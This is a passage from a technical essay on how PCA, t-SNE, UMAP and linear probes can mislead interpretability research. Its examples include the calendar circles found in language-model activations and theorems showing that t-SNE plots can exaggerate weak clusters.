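Neuroscientists had already run into this problem. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) reanalysed recordings of 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys comparing two vibrations on a fingertip. Their version of PCA separates activity related to the stimulus from activity related to the monkey's decision. The second and third decision components looked like the first and second time derivatives of the leading one, but these were probably artefacts, for reasons explained in an appendix.

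Suppose that every neuron responds with the same bump of activity z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and its own small time shift τᵢ. Shifts like these are hard to avoid if the neurons come from different recording sessions. A Taylor expansion gives

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

Without the shifts, the population's activity would move along a single direction, with entries aᵢ. The shifts add a second direction, with entries aᵢτᵢ, along which activity follows the derivative z′. If the two directions are at right angles, PCA returns approximately z and z′ as separate components, and the next term in the expansion contributes z″.

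The derivative of a bump is positive as the bump rises and negative as it falls, which looks like one cycle of a wave. Plotting the derivative against the bump gives a closed loop, although each neuron's activity has risen and fallen only once. When Kobak and colleagues simulated neurons with randomly shifted Gaussian bumps, the first component resembled the bump and the next ones looked like higher harmonics.

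*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that the effect is much more general. In their commentary on Shinn's paper, titled *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording explain that oscillating components appear whenever the signals are smooth in time or space, or are brief and shifted relative to one another. They note that researchers in the 1990s had already obtained Fourier components by applying PCA to natural images, which are smooth in space. Since almost everything in the world changes gradually, very different datasets can have nearly the same components. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three datasets that have the same principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur.

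Dyer and Kording recommend methods with less rigid assumptions than PCA, but these methods have problems too. For example, jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotations in neural activity, has found rotations in data that had none.

The argument also applies to language models if we replace time with months and neurons with activation coordinates. If each coordinate rises and falls gradually around its own time of year, PCA produces waves with one, two and three cycles a year, even though no coordinate follows such a wave.

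### The calendar in word counts

Karkada and colleagues asked why the months' similarity should depend only on their separation, and traced it to how often words occur near each other in text. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j occur within a few words of each other. For the words in a set such as the months, they assume that

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · C(distance between i and j)

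Translation symmetry here means that April and June occur together as often as September and November do, after adjusting for how common each word is.

Their proofs concern word embeddings such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from these pairwise counts. Earlier work had shown that the vectors approximately factorise the matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

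An entry of M is positive if its two words occur together more often than chance predicts. If the word vectors have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, the inner products of the vectors equal the entries of M. Translation symmetry then makes the months' Gram matrix circulant, and the sinusoids follow as before.

The theory also predicts that, when similarity decays exponentially over a distance σ, the component with frequency k has an amplitude proportional to √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)) in the limit of many points. Low-frequency components are therefore the largest, so two-dimensional plots show plain circles and horseshoes, and the ripples appear only when a third dimension is plotted.

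To test this, Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The month counts were close to circulant, and an exponential curve fitted them well except for the counts of a month near itself. The month vectors formed the predicted circle. The year vectors traced the predicted Lissajous curves, with kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia's many articles about those years break the symmetry. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the vectors for the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

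They found the same circle and open curve in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The word "May" is an exception because it is also a verb. Its fixed word vector is so distorted that they left it out when computing the components. In Gemma, "May" on its own was also away from the circle, but moved towards its expected position when the prompt was "The month of the year is May".

The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the components, but usually not their absolute size, because the real M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The proofs do not cover transformers, so the agreement with Gemma is an observation that the theory makes plausible but does not prove.

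The next experiment shows that the circle depends little on months co-occurring. For every pair of months, the researchers replaced the co-occurrence count with the value expected for unrelated words, which sets that part of M to zero. They changed only these counts and left the text alone. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but that would also have changed the counts for all the other words in those sentences.

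With 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the correct order after the researchers erased the month-to-month values from the data. The inner products of the months' vectors were also close to the erased values.

The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" occurs with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The twelve months and just ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not recover the order. In a simple model with N seasonal words, the eigenvalues for the time of year grow in proportion to N, while the edit always affects the same 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words it barely changes the leading eigenvectors. The number of dimensions also matters, because vectors with as many dimensions as the vocabulary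 has words could reproduce the zeros, but those with 1,000 can capture only the broad patterns, including the seasons.

Word embeddings are a good null model for the claim that months form a circle in a network because the circle is useful for calendar arithmetic. The months also form a circle in word embeddings, which are a fixed table of vectors and do no arithmetic.

### What the order adds

PCA can place the days of the week on a perfect circle but out of calendar order. This happens when the days' inner products depend only on their separation and the largest eigenvalue belongs to the frequency of two cycles per week. The circle then runs Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. This symmetry in the inner products is enough to make the circle round, but calendar order also requires neighbouring days to be the most similar, at least broadly, which is a fact about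 the model.

There are (n − 1)!/2 ways to arrange n items around a circle, ignoring starting point and direction. That gives 360 orders for the seven days of the week and 19,958,400 for the twelve months, so finding the months in order in a single plot practically rules out chance.

The days are weaker evidence than the months because researchers usually look at many plots. Someone who checks four pairs of components in each of 32 layers sees 128 plots. If the plots were independent and the orders random, at least one would show the days in calendar order about 30% of the time. For months, the probability would be about 1 in 156,000. Engels and colleagues chose the components in which the circle was clearest, but the same order in two separate models is hard to attribute to chance.

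A test in the full space avoids this choice. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, computed the average activation for each day of the week in three models and looked for the shortest closed route through the seven points. This route visited the days in calendar order every time they fitted a ring.

Some ordered quantities do not give an ordered curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for curves like Gurnee and colleagues' in three open models. For the size of numbers, measured in powers of ten, it took four or five components to capture 90% of the variance in the averages, which showed no clear order, although a linear probe predicted the size moderately well on new text (R² between 0.54 and 0.69). A smooth ordered curve, when it appears, therefore shows that the model represents neighbouring values similarly.

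Their clearest positive result, on the nesting depth of brackets, is weaker than it looks. The first component held more than 90% of the variance, which they interpret as a one-dimensional curve. But in the model whose similarities they plotted, depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical averages, and depth 0 was far from the rest. One outlying point is enough to put most of the variance on a single line, whether or not the other depths are in order.

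### Swapping one day for another

The order of the points around the circle shows what the model has learned about the calendar, but not whether the model uses the circle. Engels and colleagues tested whether it does with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Correct on days (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
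| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic even though it has the circles. A circle in calendar order therefore doesn't imply that a model can calculate with it.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers took the activations at the word for the starting day or month and reduced them to five principal components. They trained a linear probe on those components to map the days to evenly spaced points on a circle. To replace Monday with Thursday, for example, they set the activation's position in the probe's plane to Thursday's point on the circle. They set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of Monday in the activation could influence the answer. They did this 294 times for days and 1,584 times for months, and measured how far the model's output shifted from the original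 answer towards the correct answer for the new day or month.

In the early layers, the swap worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day, and usually better than replacing all five components. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was on average 2.58 higher than the old one's, or about 13 times the probability. The plane from the sparse autoencoder did nearly as well, at 2.01. It was also more robust, still giving 2.32 at layer 6, where the probe trained at layer 8 had no effect. The autoencoder result is useful evidence because the autoencoder was not trained on the task or to find circles.

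Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points on and off the circle, at 100 angles and at radii from zero to twice the normal size. They concluded that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

These swaps, like other tests that delete or transplant a subspace, are better evidence that the model uses the plane than that it uses the circle, since any seven well-separated points could identify seven days. One way to test the shape is to repeat the swap in a plane where the days form a circle in the wrong order, such as the one with two cycles per week. If that swap worked equally well, calendar order would not matter to the computation.

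There is some reason to doubt that the model calculates with the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite *Arithmetic in the wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) for a case in which a model has circles for cyclic concepts but doesn't calculate with them. According to the paper's full title, Llama uses base-10 addition instead. The swaps are compatible with this if the model reads the starting day from the plane and does the addition elsewhere.

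Another disagreement is about whether the circle represents continuous time. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that it does. Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the largest was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

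They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for Wednesday halfway towards the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation equally far in a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between late and early prompts, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but almost entirely outside the weekday plane.

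Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation steadily around the ring at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. This stepped pattern depends partly on the model's scores for the seven weekday names, which are discrete, but a weaker pattern remained after the researchers removed those names from the output. Moving the activation at layer 28 gave a smoother response, which may explain why others had reported smooth changes. A smooth response near the end of the network is therefore poor evidence of a continuous scale inside it.

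### Counting characters to the end of a line

Character counts are a fairer test of a continuous curve, because there are 150 of them and the model has to compare them with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku assigned high probability to breaks in the correct places. To do so, it has to track the length of the current line, infer the maximum width and judge whether the next word will fit.

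Averaging the activations after layer 2 for each count gave 150 vectors. Six principal components captured 95% of their variance, and the vectors formed a helix-like curve in the first three. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

In the first of two tests of the subspace, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the leading components, with a random subspace as the control, as in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. The deletion had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

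The second test used a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and whose next word should be "aluminum". At three neighbouring early layers and the last two tokens, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. This test is more specific than deletion because it gives the model a particular wrong count. But every replacement was a point on the curve, so the curve's shape remains untested.

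The ripples are real in the sense that no rotation of the space would flatten them. Gurnee and colleagues explain them as a compromise between a straight line, which would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for each count, which would take up too much of the space. Karkada and colleagues argue that ripples appear whenever similarity fades with distance. If so, their presence can't show that the model has found the best compromise. The two explanations are compatible, since the need to save space might be why similarity fades this way.

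The best evidence that the model uses the shape comes from its attention heads, which compare one token with others. Some heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that it lines up, at a fixed offset, with the curve for the line width. The match is strongest when the number of characters left on the line is within a certain range, and several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of that number.

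Sinusoids are well suited to shifting every position by the same amount. If a position x has the coordinates cos kx and sin kx, the shift is a rotation, which a single matrix can carry out for all positions. If the counts were in random order along the curve, no single rotation would produce the same offset for all of them. Here the model appears to use the order of the counts along the curve, although the smoothness of text statistics may well be enough to create curves like these.

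## Clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots

PCA tends to show gradual change as a smooth curve, while t-SNE and UMAP are more likely to break it into clusters. t-SNE and UMAP can also make weak clusters look as distinct as strong ones. Both effects result from how these two methods use distances to define neighbours.

### How t-SNE places its points

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) presented the method as a variation on an older one that crowded points together in the middle of the plot. It starts from the squared distances dᵢⱼ² between n points. For each point i, it gives every other point j an affinity:

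p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²), summed over all k ≠ i

The affinities of point i add up to 1 and fall off with distance like a Gaussian of width σᵢ. The perplexity, which the user chooses, fixes this width. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ until the entropy of the affinities, −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i), equals log₂ of the perplexity. If a point's affinity were divided equally among 30 others, its perplexity would be 30. The algorithm then averages the two directions:

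pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

The dots on the plot, at positions y₁, …, yₙ, have affinities too, but these follow a t-distribution instead of a Gaussian:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all k ≠ l

The t-distribution has a heavy tail. At a distance of 5, the term 1/(1 + 25) is about 0.04, whereas a standard Gaussian has fallen to 0.000004 of its peak. Two points with a small affinity in the data can therefore be far apart on the plot. This relieves the crowding and also opens wide gaps between groups.

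Finally, t-SNE moves the dots by gradient descent to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of affinities differ:

KL = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

Two dots attract each other if pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ and repel each other if it is smaller. Separating two close neighbours adds a large penalty, because pᵢⱼ multiplies the logarithm, while putting two unrelated points side by side adds only a small one.

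The descent begins with early exaggeration, in which the algorithm multiplies every affinity pᵢⱼ by a constant. The original paper used 4, and scikit-learn uses 12 by default. Attraction then outweighs repulsion, so related points contract into tight clusters that can still move past one another. After this phase, the algorithm restores the original affinities and the clusters spread out. According to Bergam and colleagues, Cai and Ma proved in 2022 that early exaggeration is asymptotically equivalent to spectral clustering, so t-SNE begins with something close to a clustering algorithm.

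### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced UMAP in 2018. For each point i, it finds the k nearest neighbours and the distance ρᵢ to the very nearest. Each neighbour j then gets the weight

w(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ)

The nearest neighbour always has weight 1, however far away it is. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k, and it combines the two directions as wᵢⱼ = w(j|i) + w(i|j) − w(j|i)·w(i|j). On the plot, the corresponding weight is vᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ), where a and b depend on a setting for how tightly dots may pack. The loss is a cross-entropy:

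Σᵢⱼ [wᵢⱼ log(wᵢⱼ/vᵢⱼ) + (1 − wᵢⱼ) log((1 − wᵢⱼ)/(1 − vᵢⱼ))]

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. To save time, the software applies the push to only a few randomly chosen points at each step.

| | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fall-off in the data | Gaussian in the distance | Exponential in the distance beyond the nearest neighbour |
| How each point's scale is set | Entropy equals log₂ of the perplexity | Weights add up to log₂ k |
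| Normalisation | All affinities on the plot share one total | Each pair has its own weight |
| Loss | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Cross-entropy |

t-SNE and UMAP give every point its own scale σᵢ, which is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. A compact cluster and a diffuse one can therefore appear the same size. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists this loss of density information among the known artefacts of such plots, along with trajectories that don't exist and exaggerated differences between clusters.

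UMAP's apparent advantage over t-SNE in preserving global structure disappears if both methods start from the same initial layout, as Kobak and Linderman (2019) showed in *UMAP does not preserve global structure any better than t-SNE*. People often choose UMAP because they expect it to arrange the clusters more faithfully. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, for example, describes it as arguably preserving more of the global structure.

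### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Suppose we add the same constant C to every squared distance between different points. The numerator of p(j|i) becomes

exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + C)/2σᵢ²) = exp(−C/2σᵢ²) · exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²)

The numerator and every term of the denominator gain the same factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. The affinities and their entropy are therefore unchanged for each value of σᵢ, so a given perplexity yields the same σᵢ as before. Since t-SNE uses the data only through these affinities, its optimisation problem is also unchanged.

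We can always add such a constant by giving each of the n points its own new coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

For example, suppose two clusters of 500 points have a distance of 1 between points in the same cluster and 3 between points in different clusters, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. If σᵢ² = 2, a point's affinity to a member of its own cluster is exp(8/4), or about 7.4, times its affinity to a member of the other.

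Adding 1,000 to each squared distance changes them from 1 and 9 to 1,001 and 1,009. The distances are then 31.64 and 31.76, a difference of 0.4%. The ratio of affinities is still exp(8/4), and t-SNE can produce any plot from the second dataset that it can produce from the first. Yet the gap between the clusters accounts for 80% of the variance in the first dataset and 0.5% in the second.

This invariance is useful if the constant comes from noise, as in the model that Sansford and colleagues analysed. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances became almost equal, but t-SNE showed the two clouds just as clearly. But in another dataset, the constant could come from real variation within the groups, and the plot would look the same.

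UMAP subtracts ρᵢ from the plain distance, not the squared one. Adding a constant to every plain distance therefore leaves its weights exactly as they were, because ρᵢ grows by the same amount. Adding C to every squared distance does change them, but only up to a point. For large C,

√(d² + C) − √(ρ² + C) ≈ (d² − ρ²)/(2√C)

The factor 1/(2√C) is the same for every neighbour, so σᵢ cancels it. For a point with k = 3 neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes the weights only to 1, 0.46 and 0.13. UMAP therefore lacks t-SNE's exact invariance, but like t-SNE it turns distance differences of a fraction of a percent into large differences in weight.

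### Impostor datasets

Bergam and colleagues used this invariance to prove a theorem about the silhouette score, a common measure of how distinct clusters are. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the dataset's score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and 0 means no separation. In the example above, adding 1,000 lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.004.

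The theorem applies to any dataset with a defined silhouette score and at least two points in every cluster. For any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with ε times the score and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. The proof works by shrinking the data while adding a constant to the squared distances, so that the score falls continuously towards zero and passes through every value on the way. A plot with a perfect score of 1 can also come from data with any score between 0 and 1. Similar results hold for two other measures of clustering.

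They built such an impostor for a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor's t-SNE plot was essentially indistinguishable from the real one, although distance barely separated its clusters. UMAP also drew much the same clusters for both datasets but placed them differently, as expected from the small change in its weights.

The impostor preserves the ranking of distances between pairs of points, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. The clusters are arguably still there and only their strength has changed, but researchers often want to know how strong they are. A wide gap on a t-SNE plot of activations suggests that a model keeps two kinds of input far apart, but t-SNE would draw that gap even if the separation accounted for only half a percent of the variance.

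Bergam and colleagues showed that any t-SNE plot can come from nearly equidistant points. To illustrate this, they took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by no more than 1%. Different changes produced very different plots in both t-SNE and UMAP. The researchers chose the changes to produce particular plots, and random changes of the same size would be very unlikely to do so. Still, when distances are nearly equal, small errors in them can have a large effect on the plot.

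Many people run PCA first and give t-SNE only the leading components, which breaks the exact invariance. The added constant raises the variance equally along all n − 1 directions that the points span, so for 2,638 points, 50 components would keep only about 2% of the added variance. But even with this step, Bergam and colleagues found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores in simulations with two Gaussian clouds.

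### One added point, and outliers that vanish

Bergam and colleagues also sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and the t-SNE plot showed two clear clusters. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

In a standard Gaussian cloud with 2,000 dimensions, two points are typically 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. If two such clouds have centres less than about 89 apart, a point added at the overall mean is the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. t-SNE therefore gives the added point a large share of each point's affinity, which leaves less to hold each cluster together. The effect is greatest at low perplexity, but it also appeared at ordinary settings and with 5,000 points. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could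 distort its clusters.

A similar attack worked on 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which the language model RoBERTa had turned into 1,024-dimensional vectors. Adding 220 points between the groups roughly halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. A researcher could do something similar by accident, for instance by adding the average activation to a plot as a landmark.

t-SNE makes the opposite error with outliers, drawing them too close to the other points. Each point's affinities add up to 1 before averaging, so in a dataset of n points, even a very remote point has a total affinity of at least 1/(2n) to the rest, which pulls it in. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). In a t-SNE plot of many points, this ratio can't exceed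 about 3.3, whatever the data, and in practice it was seldom above 0.2.

In a sample of 5,050 card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the frauds from the other transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together. UMAP also hides outliers and tends to place them deeper inside clusters than t-SNE does. A t-SNE or UMAP plot without stray points is therefore not evidence that a model treats all inputs alike.

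### Splits in continuous data

t-SNE can also split data that have no gap. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, studied this by working out where t-SNE would place a new point if all the other points stayed fixed. This gives a map from the original space to the plane, and jumps in the map show where the plot separates points that were close together.

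Liu and colleagues sampled 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds in the plane. The data were already two-dimensional, so they could be plotted directly without distortion. At a perplexity of 50, t-SNE still pushed the points in the overlap to one side or the other, leaving two separate clusters. When they moved a new point steadily from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other, its position in the t-SNE plot jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way.

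At long range, the attraction between two dots in t-SNE is inversely proportional to the distance between them. If a point is equally similar to two clusters, its dot could balance halfway between them, but if the dot moves slightly towards one cluster, that cluster's pull becomes stronger. Liu and colleagues proved that the midpoint is a saddle of the loss when the clusters are far apart. The plot therefore has no stable place for mixed cases and shows them as clear members of one group.

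At a perplexity of 5, the same data broke into many small fragments. The loss has many local minima at this perplexity, and dots get stuck in nearby ones.

Liu and colleagues propose a diagnostic for each kind of tear. For the perturbation score, they shift a point by a set amount in either direction along each of the first three principal components and record the furthest its dot moves. High scores mark places where the plot may have split something continuous. The singularity score measures how sensitive a dot is to a very small shift in its point. It is the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives at that dot. Many high scores scattered at random suggest fragments.

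One test of the perturbation score used a Swiss roll, a flat strip rolled up in three dimensions. With 1,000 points and a perplexity of 150, t-SNE cut the strip in two. The high scores lay along the cut, while two earlier diagnostics flagged most of the plot as unreliable.

A test on a neural network was less decisive. The researchers applied t-SNE to the internal features that ResNet-18, an image classifier, computed for ordinary photographs and for pictures of textures, which it had not been trained on. t-SNE placed some textures inside tidy clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles. On average across these three clusters, the perturbation score ranked a misplaced texture above a genuine member 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is therefore useful as a warning, but a low score is not enough to show that a particular point belongs in its cluster.

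The singularity score is mainly a guide to choosing the perplexity. For 421 mouse stem cells it gave a perplexity of 25, where another method had given 3, and distances to neighbours on the plot then matched the original distances better (a median correlation of 0.56 instead of 0.50). In simulations, Liu and colleagues also count tighter clusters as a sign of success. Tightness is a questionable measure on its own, because overlapping groups also look tighter when t-SNE separates them falsely.

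Both scores assume that adding or changing one point leaves the others roughly where they were. In tests with 1,000 to 5,000 points, the rest of the layout changed by 3% to 7%. The assumption does not hold for the point that Bergam and colleagues placed at the mean, so the scores could miss that kind of failure.

### Too many neighbours for a plane

A better algorithm could avoid some of these problems, but no algorithm can preserve every neighbourhood in two dimensions. Suppose that a point has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another. On the plot, all six should be within some distance r of the central point and more than r from each other. The directions from the centre to any two of them must then differ by more than 60°, which leaves room for only five. In high dimensions, such a hub can have hundreds of neighbours, as the point at the mean of the two Gaussian clouds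 does.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) generalized this argument in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They represent the data as a graph that links neighbours, and ask how many dimensions a layout needs if all linked pairs must be closer than some threshold and all unlinked pairs at least that far apart. For almost all graphs with n points, a Euclidean layout needs at least about n/15 dimensions, so a thousand points would need at least 66.

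"Almost all graphs" means graphs in which each pair of points is linked as if by a coin toss, and real neighbour graphs are much more orderly. If every point has the same small number of neighbours, the required dimension grows only like the logarithm of n. The bounds are also much lower if the layout may use any distance, not just the Euclidean one. In that case, for the strict threshold, the basic bound rules out two-dimensional layouts only above about a million points. The theorem shows that the required dimension grows with the number of points, but it doesn't establish how bad a given plot of a few thousand activations is.

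Data with clear clusters can still be hard to lay out accurately in few dimensions. Snoeck and colleagues analysed random graphs in which points link more often within a group than between groups. Even when every point was linked to its whole group, a layout that left a margin between neighbours and non-neighbours needed a number of dimensions that grew with log n, where n is the number of points. A plot can therefore show the right groups while misplacing many points relative to one another.

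### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists have argued about this most, because they routinely plot cells by the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the plot. The average Jaccard distance, the share of the combined neighbours found in only one set, was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30.

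For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while keeping the distances between them as accurate as it could. They measured how well each plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and sometimes better. They concluded that the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots are arbitrary and that the plots are counterproductive even for exploring data.

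In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP give up by design. Lause and colleagues instead looked at each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the plot:

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cell type correctly predicted from plot neighbours | over 90% | under 62% |
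| Original neighbours that remain neighbours | over 15% | under 5% |

The second row was below 40% for every method, so both sides agree that most of a cell's neighbours on the plot are not its true nearest neighbours. Lause and colleagues show that the neighbours on the plot are still usually cells of the same type, which is less often true in the elephant plot. This is a convincing answer to the claim that the plots are arbitrary.

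One could object that the cell types came from clustering the same data, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and got the same result. Their reply addresses only the elephant argument. Chari and Pachter also point out that common software packages pass the same neighbour graph to the clustering algorithm and the plotting method. If the clusters then separate neatly on the plot, this does not independently confirm that they exist, and the same would be true for activations.

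Silhouette scores were much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data, a result the two sides can interpret differently. Lause and colleagues suggest that noise had obscured the clusters in the high-dimensional distances and that the plots recovered them. Bergam and colleagues' theorem implies that t-SNE would also raise the score if the clusters were truly weak. Only an analysis of the original data can distinguish these cases, for example by checking whether the variation within clusters is reproducible or just noise.

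Bergam and colleagues credit Linderman and Steinerberger and, separately, Arora, Hu and Kothari with proving that t-SNE will display the clusters in data made up of sufficiently well-separated, roughly spherical clusters. These theorems don't prove that clusters in a plot are also in the data, which is what someone looking at a plot needs to know. Their conditions are also strict. In 2021 Yang, Chen and Corander found real datasets with clear clusters that didn't meet the conditions, and t-SNE failed to show those clusters properly at any reasonable setting.

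Lause and colleagues accept that nobody should trust distances on these plots or use them for quantitative analysis, and they advise checking every finding in the original space. But unlike Chari and Pachter, they think the plots are a good place to start looking. The evidence so far supports them when the question is which points belong together, rather than how far apart the groups are.

If expected clusters are missing from a plot, or an unexpected one appears, it helps to check the neighbour graph that the method builds before it lays out the points. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) defines two measures for this. A point's precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label, and its recall reflects how many of the points with that label it links to. If the graph already mixes the labels, a layout based on it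 can't be expected to separate them. If the graph separates them but the plot doesn't, the problem is in the layout. Precision favours small neighbourhoods, so it needs to be read together with recall.

### Attention and feed-forward outputs in a language model

In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) used UMAP to study GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B. They ran the models on passages from old books and collected the vectors that the attention and feed-forward parts of each middle block add to the residual stream. They fitted UMAP to 100,000 of these vectors, chosen at random, and used the fitted map to place another 500,000 on the plot.

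The attention and feed-forward vectors occupied separate regions. Ning and colleagues inferred that the two kinds of output are persistently separate in the model's own space, and they believe they are the first to document this. As further evidence, they report that the separation appeared in every UMAP run and in PCA.

Repeated runs show that the random parts of the algorithm didn't create the pattern. The algorithm could still have exaggerated it, since every run starts from much the same distances. Leaving most of the plotted vectors out of the fitting doesn't help much either. When Chari and Pachter put uniformly random points through a UMAP fitted to single-cell data, it arranged them in a structure like that of the cells.

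PCA plots are better evidence because they don't inflate small differences in this way. But Ning and colleagues averaged the vectors over all text samples before plotting them. With 64 samples for LLaMa, averaging shrinks independent variation between texts by a factor of eight, so two groups that overlap heavily could look well separated. The PCA plots are evidence that the average outputs differ, but they don't show whether individual outputs separate.

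Apparent clusters in a UMAP plot are worth checking against the original vectors. In one appendix, some UMAP plots of LLaMa had a few stray dots far from the rest. Two of these dots, from different texts, practically overlapped, but their original vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of only about 0.08.

The same kind of check could test the main claim. LLaMa's middle section has 22 blocks and so 44 parts that write to the residual stream. Each part might have its own region, in which case UMAP could draw 44 islands whose arrangement would be weak evidence about attention in general. To test this, one could find each output vector's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in the original 4,096 dimensions, leaving out vectors from the same block or the same text. Every remaining block contributes equal numbers of attention and feed-forward vectors, so if the kind of part made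 no difference, about half of the neighbours would be of the same kind as the vector itself.

A share well above half, across most blocks, would support Ning and colleagues' inference, and a share near half would refute it. To judge how far above half is enough, one could randomly choose whether to swap the labels "attention" and "feed-forward" in each block, then recompute the share. With 22 blocks there are about two million distinct ways to do this, and the true labels should give a higher share than nearly all of them. The test would be much weaker for GPT-2's seven middle blocks, which allow only 64.

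If the separation passes the test, the next step would be to subtract each part's average output and repeat the test. If the separation then vanished, attention and feed-forward parts would differ mainly in the constant vectors they add regardless of the text. If it remained, they would also differ in how their outputs respond to the text, which is the more interesting interpretation of the plot.

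## Linear probes that fit arbitrary labels

t-SNE can exaggerate a small difference between two groups, but it works without knowing which point belongs to which. A linear probe is trained on the labels, so in enough dimensions it can separate groups that don't differ at all. With activations of 4,096 numbers, a probe can split a few thousand examples perfectly into two classes even if someone assigned the classes by tossing a coin.

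### Cover's theorem

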